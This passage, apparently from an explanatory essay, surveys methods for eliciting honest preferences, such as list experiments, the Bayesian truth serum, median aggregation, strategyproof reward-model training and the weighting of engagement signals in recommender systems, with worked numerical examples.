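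Anonymous answers can still help estimate how much people distort. Suppose a service asks a random half of its viewers to rate films anonymously and the other half to do so under their names. If the anonymous ratings are honest, the difference between the averages estimates m, the distortion everybody shares. If distortion is also unrelated to taste, and noise is equal in both groups, the difference between the variances estimates β². The service needs β² to avoid the scoring trap described earlier and to choose the right amount of shrinkage.

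A list experiment hides individual answers even from the researcher. People in one random group read four harmless statements and report how many apply to them, but not which ones. People in another group read the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I avoid films I enjoy because they would look bad in my history". If the groups average 1.8 and 2.2 statements, the difference of 0.4 implies that about 40 per cent of people avoid such films. If only 25 per cent admit this when asked directly, the other 15 per cent are apparently hiding it.

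The added privacy makes the estimate much noisier. If the number of harmless statements that apply has a standard deviation of 1, this experiment needs about 19 times as many people as a direct question to reach the same precision. It also estimates only the share of a group to whom the sensitive statement applies, so it can't improve a model of one person. And a participant who reports that all five statements apply reveals that the sensitive one does.

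### Rewarding honest answers

Researchers can't check whether someone really likes documentaries, so they can't pay for correct answers as they can with questions about the economy. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards honesty without such a check. Each participant answers the question and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted and loses points if it is less common. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

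The method relies on people treating their own tastes as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose either 40 or 20 per cent of viewers prefer documentaries, and both figures seem equally likely beforehand. A documentary fan should expect 33 per cent of viewers to share her preference, while a comedy fan should expect only 29 per cent to prefer documentaries. Comedy fans' predictions lower the average, so the documentary fan expects her own answer to be surprisingly common.

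The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. If everyone else is honest, the documentary fan expects 0.05 points for telling the truth and −0.06 for claiming to prefer comedies. A comedy fan expects 0.01 for the truth and −0.10 for claiming to prefer documentaries. Both therefore expect a higher score for honesty, and holding a minority taste carries no penalty.

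However, the proof assumes many participants who start with the same beliefs about the population and expect each other to be honest. Few participants will calculate their best strategy, so they also have to believe that honesty will get them the largest reward. That reward must outweigh whatever they gain from misreporting, which could be a better feed for years. The method also can't correct a sincere mistake, because a viewer who wrongly believes she loves documentaries will get the largest reward by saying so.

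### The mean and the median

Another approach is to make exaggeration less effective, for example by using the median of people's reports instead of the mean. Suppose three people share a home page and report how many documentaries it should show. Their honest answers are 2, 3 and 4, so the mean and the median are both 3. If the person who wants 4 reports 7 instead, the mean rises to the 4 she wants, but the median stays at 3.

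Using the median removes the incentive for such misreporting if the outcome is a single number and each person likes outcomes less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Hervé Moulin published the classic analysis of voting rules for them in 1980. The person who wants 4 can't raise the median by asking for more. She could lower it by reporting less than 3, but that would make the result worse for her. The person who wants 3 already gets it, so she has no reason to misreport.

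The median has drawbacks even when everyone is honest. It discards information about how far the other answers lie from the middle. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the sample is large, the median needs about 57 per cent more answers than the mean for the same precision. It also doesn't remove a shared distortion, since if everybody adds one star, the median rises by one star.

Using the median also does little to prevent a person from distorting a model of her own preferences. A viewer who exaggerates one rating hardly changes the median of her ratings, but if she exaggerates them all, the median shifts too.

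### Strategyproof training

A method is strategyproof if no one can get a result she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. Training a reward model on pooled comparisons isn't strategyproof. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), it can work like a Borda count, an election in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. An annotator may then help her favourite response by ranking its closest rival below responses she considers worse.

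*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how an annotator can gain by misreporting her preferences when a method fits a reward function to each annotator and adds them up. Suppose one annotator cares only about brevity and another only about formality. Response A scores 0.5 on both, and response B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for formality. If both annotators are honest, A wins with a total value of 1, against 0.75 for B. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike formality as much as she likes brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. She gains 0.25, and the other annotator loses 0.5.

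Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible result. The proof uses a theorem about voting, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one annotator out of ten works badly if the other nine want the opposite. This k-fold loss is a worst case, though the paper's abstract describes it as inevitable. Annotators who mostly agree would lose much less.

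To avoid this limit, the researchers assume that a system can set every feature independently. In the example, a response with 0.75 for brevity and 0.5 for formality would also have to exist. It would satisfy both annotators, so neither would need to lie. Their method fits a reward model to each annotator, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the responses that do best under cautious estimates of those medians. An annotator who wants more brevity gains little by exaggerating, because a larger weight doesn't move the median if hers was already above it.

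The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating the weights can still let annotators benefit from lying. The upper bound on that benefit halves when each annotator supplies four times as many comparisons. But one term in the error bound grows with the number of annotators, so if that number doubles, each annotator must supply about four times as many comparisons to keep the term constant. The guarantee also relies on the median weight being close to the mean, which may not hold if a minority cares much more than everyone else.

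In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that the system already has each person's reported preferences and ask how to combine them. One strategyproof rule takes a vote on every question the system will face, counting which response each person prefers but not how strongly. Another, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows her reported preferences. No one gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if she is picked, and then the system follows it.

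Both rules ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose six people value direct answers at 1 point each and four value careful qualifications at 3 points each. Qualified answers would give a total of 12 points, but direct answers would win a majority vote and give only 6. Random dictatorship would give 8.4 points on average. Asking people how strongly they feel could recover the lost points, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate.

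Paying people for honesty is an alternative. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) mentions several proposals for this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. It is unclear how much either approach is needed, because these theoretical results don't show how many annotators try to steer a model. People doing paid piecework may care more about finishing quickly, and a strategyproof rule doesn't make them answer more carefully.

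### Choosing which signals to use

Designers can also change which behaviour a recommender system counts. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) propose judging signals such as clicks, likes and shares by three criteria. A signal is faithful to value if people give it more often to content they value on reflection. It resists strategy if content producers find it hard to manipulate. It is noisy if the system can't predict it precisely, for example because it has little data.

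In their model, two producers compete to appear first in a user's feed, and the system ranks them by a weighted sum of predicted behaviours. The best weight for the user is proportional to

**faithfulness / noise variance**

Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 2 and a noise variance of 4, while clicks have a faithfulness of 1 and a noise variance of 1. Clicks should then get twice the weight of likes, although they are less faithful. With these weights, the system ranks the better item first 84 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if the weights reflect only faithfulness and 76 per cent if it uses only likes.

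How hard a signal is to manipulate doesn't affect which weights are best for users in this model. Both producers find manipulation equally hard, so they put the same effort into it, such as by writing clickbait headlines, and their efforts cancel out. This effort is still wasteful for producers, who do better when the system favours signals that are hard to manipulate. But if one producer could manipulate clicks more easily than the other, their efforts would no longer cancel out, and clicks would become a worse guide for users too.

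Milli and colleagues tested the formula on reactions to links shared on Facebook in 2017, from a dataset of about 70 million. They compared it with weights based only on faithfulness and with Facebook's own weights, which reportedly counted an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" five times as much as a like. Of the three, their formula selected the links with the highest estimated value to users. Its selections also included less misinformation and came from better-quality websites.

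The test used existing reactions and didn't show the new rankings to anyone, so it doesn't show how producers or users would respond. Milli and colleagues also chose the "love" reaction as their standard for value and judged the other reactions by their correlation with it. But Facebook friends can see these reactions, and if people use "love" to appear kind, the formula counts that performance as value. The researchers suggest that a platform could measure value with surveys instead, though survey answers can be performative too.
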